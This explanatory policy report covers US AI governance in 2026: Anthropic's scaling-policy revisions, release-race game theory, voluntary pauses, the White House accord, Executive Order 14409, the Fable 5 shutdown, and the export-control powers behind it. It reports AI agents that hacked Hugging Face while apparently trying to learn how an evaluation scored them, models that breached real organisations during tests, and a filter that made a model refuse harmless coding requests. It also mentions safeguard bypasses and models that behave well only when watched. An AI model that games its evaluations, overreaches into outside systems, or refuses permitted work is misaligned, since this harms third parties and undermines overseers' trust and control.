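Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. If the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would have to stop, even if its rivals carried on. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed this commitment.

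Anthropic justified the change by arguing that the risk to society depends on what all developers do. If a careful company pauses while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace of development, and the careful one can no longer do useful safety research at the frontier. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It therefore separated what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. The policy institute GovAI points out in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that Anthropic did not weaken any of its existing safeguards.

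The new version still commits Anthropic to delay development and release in two situations. The first is when Anthropic has or will soon have a model that passes the research threshold, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. Anthropic must then be able to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, though this duty ends once it believes it has lost its lead. The second is when every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its own safety. Anthropic must then do at least as well. Neither covers what looks like the most probable situation, a close race in which at least one developer has weak safeguards.

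Anthropic has since softened the wording of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* but has not restored the promise. Version 3.1, from April, clarifies that the company remains free to pause whenever it chooses. Version 3.4, from July, adds that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases.

Anthropic now offers more information in place of the old promise. It publishes a roadmap of safety goals and grades its own progress. One goal was to build an internal system that could find ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records the goal as completed in October 2026, almost three months early. Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. These reports must cover any unreleased model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research,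 so they give outsiders some view of internal deployment.

Anthropic has to get an outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a model past the research threshold and omits information that a reader would need to judge the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review in other cases. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has questioned the methods behind a Risk Report while agreeing that the risk is low.

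Anthropic can also rewrite the rules it applies to itself. By July 2026 it had issued nine versions of its policy, five of them that year. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists changes since the previous report to the thresholds for both AI research and novel weapons. Each change may have good technical reasons, but outsiders can't easily tell whether Anthropic corrected a threshold or moved it because a model was about to cross it.

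Anthropic's safety framework still has some effect. In November, just before its stock-market listing, the company announced that it had activated part of the framework, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), which cites the Financial Times.

### Two developers and a release date

An example with invented numbers makes Anthropic's argument more precise. Developers A and B each have a finished model and must choose whether to test it longer or release it now. The table gives A's payoff first and B's second.

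| | B tests longer | B releases early |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests longer** | 8, 8 | 3, 10 |
| **A releases early** | 10, 3 | 5, 5 |

If developer B tests, developer A gets 8 by testing too and 10 by releasing early. If B releases early, A gets 3 by testing and 5 by releasing early. So A does better by releasing early whatever B does, and the same is true for B. In game theory, this makes early release the dominant strategy. Both developers choose it and get 5 each, although they would have got 8 each if both had tested.

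The table shows payoffs only for the two developers. If an early release harms a hospital or the users of some software, neither developer's payoff changes, so both would still release early even if the harm were ten times larger.

A penalty can change their choice. If early release costs the developer an amount *p*, it earns 10 − *p* against a rival that tests and 5 − *p* against a rival that doesn't. Testing is better in the first case if 10 − *p* < 8, and in the second if 5 − *p* < 3. Both conditions hold when *p* > 2. With such a penalty, both developers test, get 8 each, and never pay it. Both are better off than without the penalty, which is one reason a company might sincerely ask for regulation. The expected penalty has to exceed 2, so if an authority catches only one early release in four, the fine has to exceed 8.

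Reputation and liability are penalties too. If a developer expects an early release to cost it more than 2 in lost customers and lawsuits, it will test even without a new law. Much of the disagreement about self-regulation is about the size of that expected loss.

A promise by only one side doesn't help. If only A commits to testing, B releases early and gets 10, while A gets 3. This is essentially why Anthropic dropped its pledge.

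Conditional promises can work better, because developers face the same choice with each new model. Suppose each developer keeps testing only while the other does, and switches permanently to early release if the other cheats. A developer that cheats gains 2 once (10 instead of 8), then loses 3 in every later round (5 instead of 8). If it values each round at a fraction *d* of the one before, those later losses have a total present value of 3*d*/(1 − *d*). This exceeds the gain of 2 whenever *d* is above 0.4, so a developer that cares moderately about the future will keep testing.

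Real developers are in a worse position than A and B. There are more than two of them, in more than one country, and they can't see whether a rival has tested its model. Agreeing to slow down may also be illegal. Crowell & Moring note that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. A developer that expects AI research to compound may also think that whoever wins the next round wins for good, and so have little reason to care about later rounds. Anthropic has said that "you can't do safety from second place", according to a list of complaints by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, reproduced by thezvi.

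### What went wrong in 2026

The worst known incidents of 2026 happened before release, while developers were testing or training their models. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 700 of some 1,200 agents took part (Fortune, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, 2026). METR's investigation found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation scored them.

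Hugging Face, the victim of the attack, was the first to disclose it publicly, on 16 July. OpenAI did not know for a week what its models had done. According to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), it discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. This weakens the argument that developers can oversee their models because they know them best.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during evaluations it had set up incorrectly. Some of the evaluations dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident. Calvin's list also includes a letter in which the company told Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration"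 and not as evidence of misaligned goals. The company later backed away from this claim.

Other incidents involved the government directly. In September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites over the summer, the Associated Press reported. An Anthropic test model submitted visa applications, which became the first case for the new Super Intelligence Force, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

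None of these incidents was a catastrophe, but they show that two of the leading developers could not reliably contain their own models during tests, which are supposed to be the safe part of the process. More testing before release is therefore not a complete solution, because the tests themselves can harm outsiders. Rules that apply only at release would have taken effect too late to prevent these incidents.

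Ranking companies by this record would be a mistake because much of the public evidence comes from the developers' own disclosures, and a company that looked less carefully for problems, or kept quiet about them, would appear safer. This is a serious weakness of relying on voluntary disclosure, since the companies most open about their failures suffer most for them.

### What the companies held back

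The companies also gave up some things they wanted. The table below lists the main pauses and delays by OpenAI and Anthropic. The August entries come from the companies' own posts and Axios. For the September entries, the Associated Press reported the pause, and Reuters relayed the Wall Street Journal's report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The November entry comes from Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

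| When it became public (2026) | Developer | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Training aimed at deploying its latest models | Two weeks |
| 18 August | OpenAI | Its largest planned training run | Until 28 August |
| 31 August | Anthropic | Outside hacking evaluations and riskier training environments | Several weeks for the training environments |
| Late September | OpenAI | Most training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | Until confident in additional safeguards |
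| 28 September | OpenAI | October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No new date reported |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Pre-training of its next model | At least six weeks |

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September that his company had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, though he implied that the industry did not need to slow down overall.

OpenAI's decision to shelve the release of GPT-6.1 Astra is probably the best evidence for self-regulation. In internal tests the model did not reliably stay within the limits OpenAI had set, and the company gave up a planned product although no law required it to. But shelving the release did not stop development, and by 1 December UK AISI was publishing test results for GPT-6.2 Astra.

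Anthropic moved its next pre-training run from November to January to protect its model weights better and raise its standards for alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend. Amodei, its chief executive, said that no incident or credible concern about one had prompted the delay. The company assigned more than 100 additional employees to this work and reported that it had found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its systems. Amodei called six weeks a substantial delay because the leading US companies are often only a few months apart.

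Investors apparently did not mind the announcement, as Anthropic's shares were up 8% afterward, according to Financial Times figures in HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*. One day's share price is weak evidence that caution can cost a developer less than in the example of A and B.

thezvi also reports Amodei's own list of costly choices, which includes strict filtering of biological content, the delay to Mythos and a clash with the Department of War. thezvi accepts that these came at substantial cost, but thinks that in several cases other legitimate considerations forced Anthropic's hand.

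Corporate safety commitments therefore seem to be more than publicity. Both companies have accepted delays, and OpenAI has given up a product. But each company decided for itself when to stop and when the danger had passed, and OpenAI mostly stopped after something had gone wrong. A company under greater financial pressure might have judged the same evidence differently, and nobody outside the company could have overruled it.

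Amodei does not think voluntary restraint is enough. On 12 September he published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that called for three steps: outside evaluators embedded in the companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step alone. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", as ANI reported. Embedded evaluators would help with one of the problems that A and B face, since outsiders could see whether each company had really tested its models. However, a company could ask its evaluators to leave, because the arrangement is voluntary.

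In November, Amodei proposed legislation that would let regulators block a release. Anthropic also concedes in its policy that third-party governance of all relevant developers is probably the best way to implement its industry-wide recommendations. OpenAI had called for mandatory national rules in September. Both developers have a commercial interest in such rules, but it is still telling that they say their own detailed safety frameworks are not sufficient.

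### The White House accord

The White House chose a voluntary route. By September, concern had grown because OpenAI and Anthropic had reported that their agents had hacked other companies, as Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* recounts. President Trump blamed "negative forces" for raising such worries. On 29 September he and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised to have:

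1. internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and prevent it from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways;
2. an internal team that makes sure the controls work;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same thing;
4. an independent committee of its board that receives reports from all of them and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

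This goes further than the 2023 promises, which focused on testing before release. It also covers training, where much of the trouble in 2026 occurred. Most of the leading American developers signed, which partly solves the problem of one-sided promises, but Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese developers did not.

The accord is not legally binding and has no means of enforcement, though Trump has called it "morally binding". The government does not appoint the auditors, and the accord does not prescribe a common testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. A company can therefore choose an undemanding auditor. The auditor's findings go to a committee of the company's own board, and none of the four promises requires anyone to publish them or share them with the government. The text does allow that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the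 technology evolves, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

Auditors will also have a difficult job. In Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants mandatory audits, says it is getting harder to understand why models do what they do. An auditor can confirm that a company's monitoring systems are running without being able to tell whether they would detect a model that behaves well only when watched.

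On 3 December, the administration set deadlines for the companies' promises. By 31 December 2026, each company is to hire an auditor, form the internal team and announce how it will introduce its internal controls. The wording about the board is weaker, because the White House statement that CNA reproduces says only that the companies "will aim" to have the independent committees of their own boards meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance with the accord.

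The accord gives companies until December to hire an auditor but until 31 January to adopt minimum standards for their controls, so an auditor may at first have no agreed standard to audit against. Still, the deadlines make the accord easier to check, since anyone can ask in January whether a company has hired an auditor. A company that hasn't will face embarrassment and perhaps the administration's displeasure, but it won't be fined and can keep releasing models.

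### The Super Intelligence Force

The Super Intelligence Force is supposed to follow this up. Its members are Jay Clayton, the chairman; Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They report to the president and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead*, 2026).

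The Force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted its charter, which started its 120-day clock. That period ends on about 12 February 2027. According to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, the members agreed to commission a report from the president's science advisers on three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and what they called model control and accountability. Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, will run a working group on the accord. Michael is to build a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and similar problems.

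The Force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action". But Stan reports that the meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules, so it is unclear what the leaders would do to a company that ignored them. The Force can coordinate agencies, collect information and make recommendations, but there is no sign that it can itself fine a developer or stop a release. Its members have some power through their other jobs, since the Federal Trade Commission can investigate companies and the Pentagon is an important customer. Developers may therefore take the warning seriously, but they would be responding to what particular officials might do in those jobs rather than to a published rule.

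Trump also asked the Force both to keep the United States the world leader in AI and to protect Americans' interests, and he has repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax". Officials who have to promote an industry may be slow to interrupt it. Michael's reporting system could still be useful, since federal officials need to hear about incidents sooner than they did in 2026. But without a legal duty to report, the system will contain only what developers choose to report.

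## What happened when the United States intervened in model releases in 2026?

In June 2026, three months before the accord on self-policing, the Trump administration issued an order that led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models worldwide, and it asked OpenAI to hold back the general release of GPT-5.6. Both steps came within four weeks of an executive order that disclaims any licensing of AI models.

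### From Mythos Preview to the executive order

In April, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners through a programme called Project Glasswing, though no law required this. The model's hacking abilities alarmed officials, and Anthropic says that from about that time it worked closely with the government on what became the June executive order.

By early May, White House officials were briefing Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on their first plans. Some officials wanted the government to see new models first but not have the power to block them, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). The White House's cyber office was separately working on a rule requiring the Pentagon to test models before federal, state and local governments use them. On 5 May the Commerce Department announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI,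 adding to its earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI.

On 19 May the national cyber director's office briefed OpenAI, Anthropic and Reflection AI, another US developer, on a draft executive order. Reuters' *White House briefs AI firms on plans for model review* (2026) reported that the president might sign it as soon as 21 May. He withdrew the draft that day instead. The order he signed on 2 June was a scaled-back version of the draft, according to the Hoover Institution. The draft reportedly gave the government 90 days with a model instead of 30, though the 90-day figure is unconfirmed.

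### What section 3 of the order provides

Much of Executive Order 14409 concerns the defence of government networks. Section 3 deals with releases, and it gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to set up a process. As the Federal Register text has it, the process works like this:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA develop a classified benchmark, a set of tests that measures a model's advanced cyber capabilities, and a threshold above which a model counts as a covered frontier model.
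2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building counts. The director of the NSA has the final say, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and others.
3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners. Requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure apply.
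4. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners that get the model early.
5. A final clause says that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model.

Many accounts get the 30 days wrong. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, describes them as coming before a model's public release, and so does Fortune (2026) in another article from the same day. The order counts them back from the release to other trusted partners, as the Congressional Research Service correctly explains. (The word "other" implies that the government is itself a trusted partner.)

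The difference can add weeks. Suppose a developer gives the government a model on 1 March and plans to give it to partners such as hospitals and software companies on 31 March. The government's 30 days are then over, but the public still has no access. If the partners need three weeks for repairs, the public release comes on 21 April, 51 days after the government got the model. The order sets no maximum length for the partners' stage and no minimum for the government's, which could last a few days.

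The order also doesn't specify what happens if officials dislike what they find. They can share their assessments with the developer "as appropriate" but don't have to, and the order has no procedure for refusing a model or appealing a designation. A developer that thinks the NSA has misjudged its model can't rely on the order in court, because section 5 states that the order creates no enforceable rights.

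The clause on licensing governs only how people may read section 3, and section 5 preserves agencies' powers under other laws. Ten days later, an agency required a licence under one of those laws. This did not contradict the text of the order, but it would have surprised anyone who had taken the clause as a general promise.

According to the Congressional Research Service, the president also signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, on 5 June, directing national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. Some of the agencies that examine new models may therefore also use them.

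### The Commerce Department's letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards and was for the general public, while only a small number of Glasswing partners got Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government, UK AISI and several private organisations had tested Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch. US officials had therefore already had voluntary access to the model.

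At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence to provide either model to any foreign person anywhere in the world, Rasser (2026) recounts in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. The restriction covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic says the letter gave no details of the security concern.

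Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, Americans included, because the letter took effect at once and the company had no reliable way to check each user's nationality in real time. It kept its older models running. The letter did not order a general shutdown, as the CADE Project points out in *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*. A developer that could sort its customers by nationality might have gone on serving Americans. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, therefore advised developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls to establish who is using a model.

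Restricting access by nationality is a poor way to address a faulty safeguard. If Fable 5 was too dangerous for a customer in Toronto, it was also too dangerous for an American criminal, whom the letter still allowed to use it. The letter makes more sense if officials mainly feared foreign states, or if export law was the quickest tool they had. They may also have expected Anthropic to react as it did, but no public evidence settles the question.

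Anthropic complied but objected. It argued that the bypass was narrow, that weaker models already on the market could produce the same results, and that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially halt new releases. It said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in statute. Anthropic stood to lose the most, and Rasser notes that it was unclear whether any third party had validated its technical claims. Anthropic was also in a dispute with the Pentagon at the time, so some people suspected retaliation.

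On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 for some US organisations. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 was available worldwide the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Because of this one-day gap, some accounts say the shutdown lasted 18 days and others say 19. Mythos 5 remained restricted, and on 30 June Anthropic was still working with the government to extend access to the wider group of American and foreign Glasswing partners. An update of 1 July reports that access to both models was restored but does not specify which partners that included.

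Anthropic had built an additional filter against the reported bypass, which also made Fable 5 refuse harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic reports that government testers at CAISI evaluated both the old and the new safeguards and found them very strong, but the public has only the company's account of their findings.

In the same announcement, Anthropic promised designated government partners earlier and fuller access to important new models and their safeguards, prompt warning of serious bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research. It did not present these promises as a condition for lifting the controls, and some of them continued earlier work. It also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for the severity of bypasses, partly because governments had no agreed standard for when to act.

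### GPT-5.6 and a request from the government

On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only as a limited preview. OpenAI said it had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities, and that officials had asked it to start with a small group of trusted partners. It had told the government who those partners were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited launch "bad news" because the company had planned an open one. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, quotes both statements and cites an 8 July Axios report that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. OpenAI made the models generally available on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

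The request went further than the executive order. Under section 3, a developer can give the government access to a model before trusted partners get it, and can choose those partners with the government. The section does not call for the government's approval before the developer then releases the model to the public, but OpenAI seems to have waited for it. The framework for organising such reviews was not due until 1 August, so officials had no finished procedure to follow.

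Contact with the government did not always delay a release. On 21 July, Google said it had let the government see its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release, and Forlini, who reports this, mentions no delay.

### The unpublished framework

The administration says it finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported on 3 August that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft. On 4 August, officials went through the text with invited companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, and said they would not publish it. But they also told the companies that they would hold a public event later that month to promote it, according to Semafor.

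The benchmark and the threshold are classified, but the framework is only unpublished, as Constantin (2026) explains in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. Some reports describe the framework itself as classified, apparently by mistake. A White House official told Axios that officials don't have to "broadcast" a text just because it is unclassified. Still, describing who may submit a model and how long a review takes seems unlikely to reveal a military secret.

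Outsiders know about the framework from people who attended the briefings or heard about them. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk". If the account is accurate, this definition may be broader than the order's, which refers only to cyber capabilities, because a model could also pose a national security risk by helping people make biological weapons.

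The framework reportedly excludes open-weight models, even though a review before release is most useful for them because nobody can recall an open model. It also reportedly states that nothing in it restricts open models after their developers release them.

There is a practical case for the exclusion. Chinese developers would be unlikely to submit their models to the NSA, and the government can download and test those models anyway, as CAISI did with Kimi K3. Reviewing only American open-weight models would put their developers at a disadvantage. But those developers are not sure they benefit from the exemption. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports a worry that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have the government's approval.

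The reported procedure has some features that the order doesn't mention. Officials from various parts of the administration, not just one agency, take part in a review. They want models that are as close as possible to the final product, which makes the tests more relevant but leaves less time to fix any problems. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and Axios reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models".

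Nolan reads this last rule as a limit on the developer's own staff. If so, it would cover internal deployment, which rules about release usually don't. However, a developer that volunteered would then have to stop using its best model for 30 days, which would be a large sacrifice. The rule may instead apply only to the copy that the government examines, and the leaked accounts don't make clear which reading is correct.

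A company that officials did not brief has trouble deciding whether to take part. It can't read the framework and doesn't know the threshold, so it has to ask the government whether its model is covered. Semafor reports concern in the industry that such companies will stay away for lack of information. According to Axios, many companies with less advanced systems will probably fall outside the framework anyway, but a company whose models are improving quickly would want to know in advance when they will be covered.

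### Is this de facto licensing?

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the United States now has a de facto licensing system. It concedes that no single step created this system, but says the June letter, the staged release of GPT-5.6 and the secret framework together let the president decide which standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it. The letter to Anthropic is also an implicit threat to every other developer. OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks after seeing what had happened to Anthropic.

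The think tank worries most about abuse. It gives two hypothetical examples: a president could name his own party's national committee as a trusted partner before an election and leave out the other party's, or hold back one company's model while a competitor in which his family has invested goes ahead. It does not claim that either has happened. These cases are troubling because voters and competitors might never find out about them as long as the partners and the criteria are secret.

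Critics on the right reach much the same conclusion. On 26 June, a commentator in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the order a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". He had said so when Trump signed it, and thought events since had proved him right. His main complaint was that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get approval. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, told Semafor that the secret arrangement looked "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's approach.

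Some conservatives also object to the delay itself. Blaze Media's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026) argues that a 30-day pause gives China more time to steal American technology and catch up, although it grants that the pause also gives institutions time to repair their systems. With rivals four to six months behind, a 30-day delay is a real disadvantage, but the developer can keep working on its next model in the meantime.

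The left and right agree even though they want different things. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to pass a proper oversight law, while Thierer is generally wary of burdensome regulation. Both object to rules that a company can't read. But their agreement on the label is not independent evidence that a licensing system exists, because they all rely on the same few events.

Defenders of the administration can reply that the order doesn't compel anyone and sets no fines. OpenAI could have launched GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June without breaking any published rule. A company may also have good reasons to cooperate, because it gets expert testers, lets the owners of vulnerable software fix it first, and can point to the government's involvement if something later goes wrong.

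Defenders of the intervention can add that the danger was real. By June, UK AISI had already seen Mythos Preview break into a simulated company network from start to finish. Anthropic itself accepted that someone would probably find a general way around any model's safeguards eventually. An official who has just heard of a bypass can't be sure that it is as limited as the developer says, and waiting for certainty could allow harm. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) criticizes the framework but concedes that reviewing such models before release is reasonable in principle. The Center for American Progress accepts that the June action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

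This is a better defense of the government's interest in the models than of how the government acted. A real danger is a reason to have a review, but it has little bearing on whether developers are free to decline one. Developers can also be compelled to take part without a legal duty. *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, from the newsletter hightechir, notes that taking part is a commercial advantage because the government helps choose who gets early access, and that a secret threshold forces developers to ask the government whether their models meet it. The newsletter also describes the possibility that nothing makes developers take part and the framework becomes irrelevant.

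Which outcome is more likely depends on what a developer expects to happen if it refuses. De Mooy suspects that the developers calculated that resisting would hurt them more than complying. The actual delays allow a rough version of that calculation. OpenAI waited 13 days for the general release of GPT-5.6, and Fable 5 was off the market for 19 days. If each lost day does the same damage, waiting is better than refusing only when the chance of a shutdown is above 13/19, or about 68%. But a sudden shutdown probably does more damage per day than a planned delay, because customers already depend on the model. If it does three times as much, a figure invented for illustration, the threshold falls to 13/57, or about 23%. A limited preview also brings in some money, which lowers the threshold further. So a request can be enough, without any explicit threat, if a developer thinks there is even a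 moderate chance of another letter like the one Anthropic received.

The four cases from April to July differ in ways that the label tends to hide:

| Model | What restricted it | Legal duty to wait? | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Anthropic's own decision | No | Selected partners only |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Letter from the Commerce Department | Yes, according to the government | Fable 5 off for 19 days; Mythos 5 back for some US organisations after 14 |
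| GPT-5.6 | Request from the government | None published | General release 13 days after the preview |
| Google's 3.5 Flash Cyber | None reported; the government had early access | No | No delay reported |

The GPT-5.6 case closely fits the definition of de facto licensing. OpenAI wanted to release the model to the public, officials asked it not to, and it waited for their consent. The Anthropic case differed because the letter imposed an actual licence requirement on two named models already in use. The requirement's legality is disputed, and an Anthropic customer sued over it on 23 June. As far as outsiders can tell, Mythos Preview and 3.5 Flash Cyber are examples of voluntary caution and voluntary access.

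The critics are therefore right that de facto licensing took place in the summer of 2026, and they have good reason to think it could happen again. But one clear case cannot prove that licensing is now a standing system in which every frontier developer needs the government's consent. That claim would be much stronger if other developers turned out to have postponed releases at the government's request since August.

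In some ways, a published licensing law would have been easier on the companies. Six days after the order, Heath (2026) warned in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* that it rested on broad executive discretion and bypassed ordinary rulemaking, in which agencies publish draft rules and take comments. Within two weeks, Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) described a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions that shaped the industry without clear rules. Fortune reported that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand made a similar complaint in August, writing that companies needed clear rules instead of "constantly changing dictates from the White House".

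### What is still unknown

The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders could not tell about it. (Conner also wrote the think tank's article on de facto licensing.) The White House accord of September did not supply the missing details. Crowell & Moring saw the accord as a move towards self-policing, the opposite direction from the June order. The accord and the order could operate side by side, but the administration has not explained how an auditor's findings would affect a government review, or the reverse.

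There is no public list of the models the NSA has designated as covered. It isn't known whether any developer has declined a review, or whether officials have asked for major changes to a model under the framework. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, first to a limited set of organisations, much as it had with GPT-5.6. The staged release isn't evidence that the government asked for it or reviewed the model under the framework, because OpenAI had its own reasons for caution, having just rated the model Critical for cyber capability.

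The names of the trusted partners and the criteria for choosing them are also secret. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), it was unclear in August whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner. The European Union declined to comment and the British government did not respond. Conner also asks whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments at all. The answer matters a good deal for Britain, because UK AISI had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before its launch, and it can do such work only if developers are free to give it access.

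## What legal powers does the US government already have over AI models?

No federal statute gives officials general authority over the release of AI models. When the government has intervened, it has used powers that Congress wrote for exports, military purchasing, wartime production and foreign emergencies. Each power covers only some models, customers or uses. Executive Order 14409 invokes no statute and added no new power. Heath expects that courts would quickly have stopped a mandatory version.

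### Export controls

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the president control exports of goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies it through the Export Administration Regulations, which require a licence for certain items, destinations and end uses.

BIS can use this power quickly by sending a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement at once, without a draft rule or public comments. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes how BIS had earlier used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. The act also exempts most decisions under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for suing a federal agency. A challenger therefore has to show that BIS went beyond its powers altogether or violated the Constitution.

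Until June 2026, BIS's AI export controls applied almost entirely to chips. A Biden-era rule would have put the weights of the most advanced closed models on the control list, but BIS rescinded it in May 2025. The commerce secretary therefore had no list entry to rely on when he wrote to Anthropic about Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June.

He cited two other provisions, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. One covers military-intelligence uses by users from specified countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the letter applied to foreigners of every nationality and didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. The other allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. It fits better, but it still only allows controls on exports.

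### Does a prompt export a model?

Suppose a programmer in Toronto sends a question to Fable 5 on a server in Virginia. The model computes an answer and the text travels back to Canada, while the weights stay in Virginia. A Canadian colleague on a work visa in Seattle does the same. To restrict the first programmer, Commerce has to show that something left the country. To restrict the second, it has to rely on the deemed-export rule, under which releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. (Permanent residents do not count as foreign persons.)

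Commerce could argue that the export consists of the weights, access to the running model, or the model's answers.

The weights are the easiest to control, because they are the technology itself. A licence requirement would stop Anthropic from sending a copy abroad or giving one to foreign staff. But it would not affect either programmer, since customers never receive the weights. Rozenshtein adds that the requirement might deny access to some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

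Access to a model is harder to fit into the rules. BIS explained in 2016 that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology is not one either. It has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. Commerce could argue that access amounts to release because rivals can distil a model from its answers, as Anthropic has complained that Chinese laboratories do. The Harvard Law Review finds this argument weak because the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously recover the source code from it. By the same reasoning, access to a model shouldn't count as a release just because rivals can use it to distil the model.

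In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to foreigners' remote access to controlled technology, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover such access. The government can argue that legislators sometimes clarify powers that already exist, and that a bill passed by only one chamber is not law.

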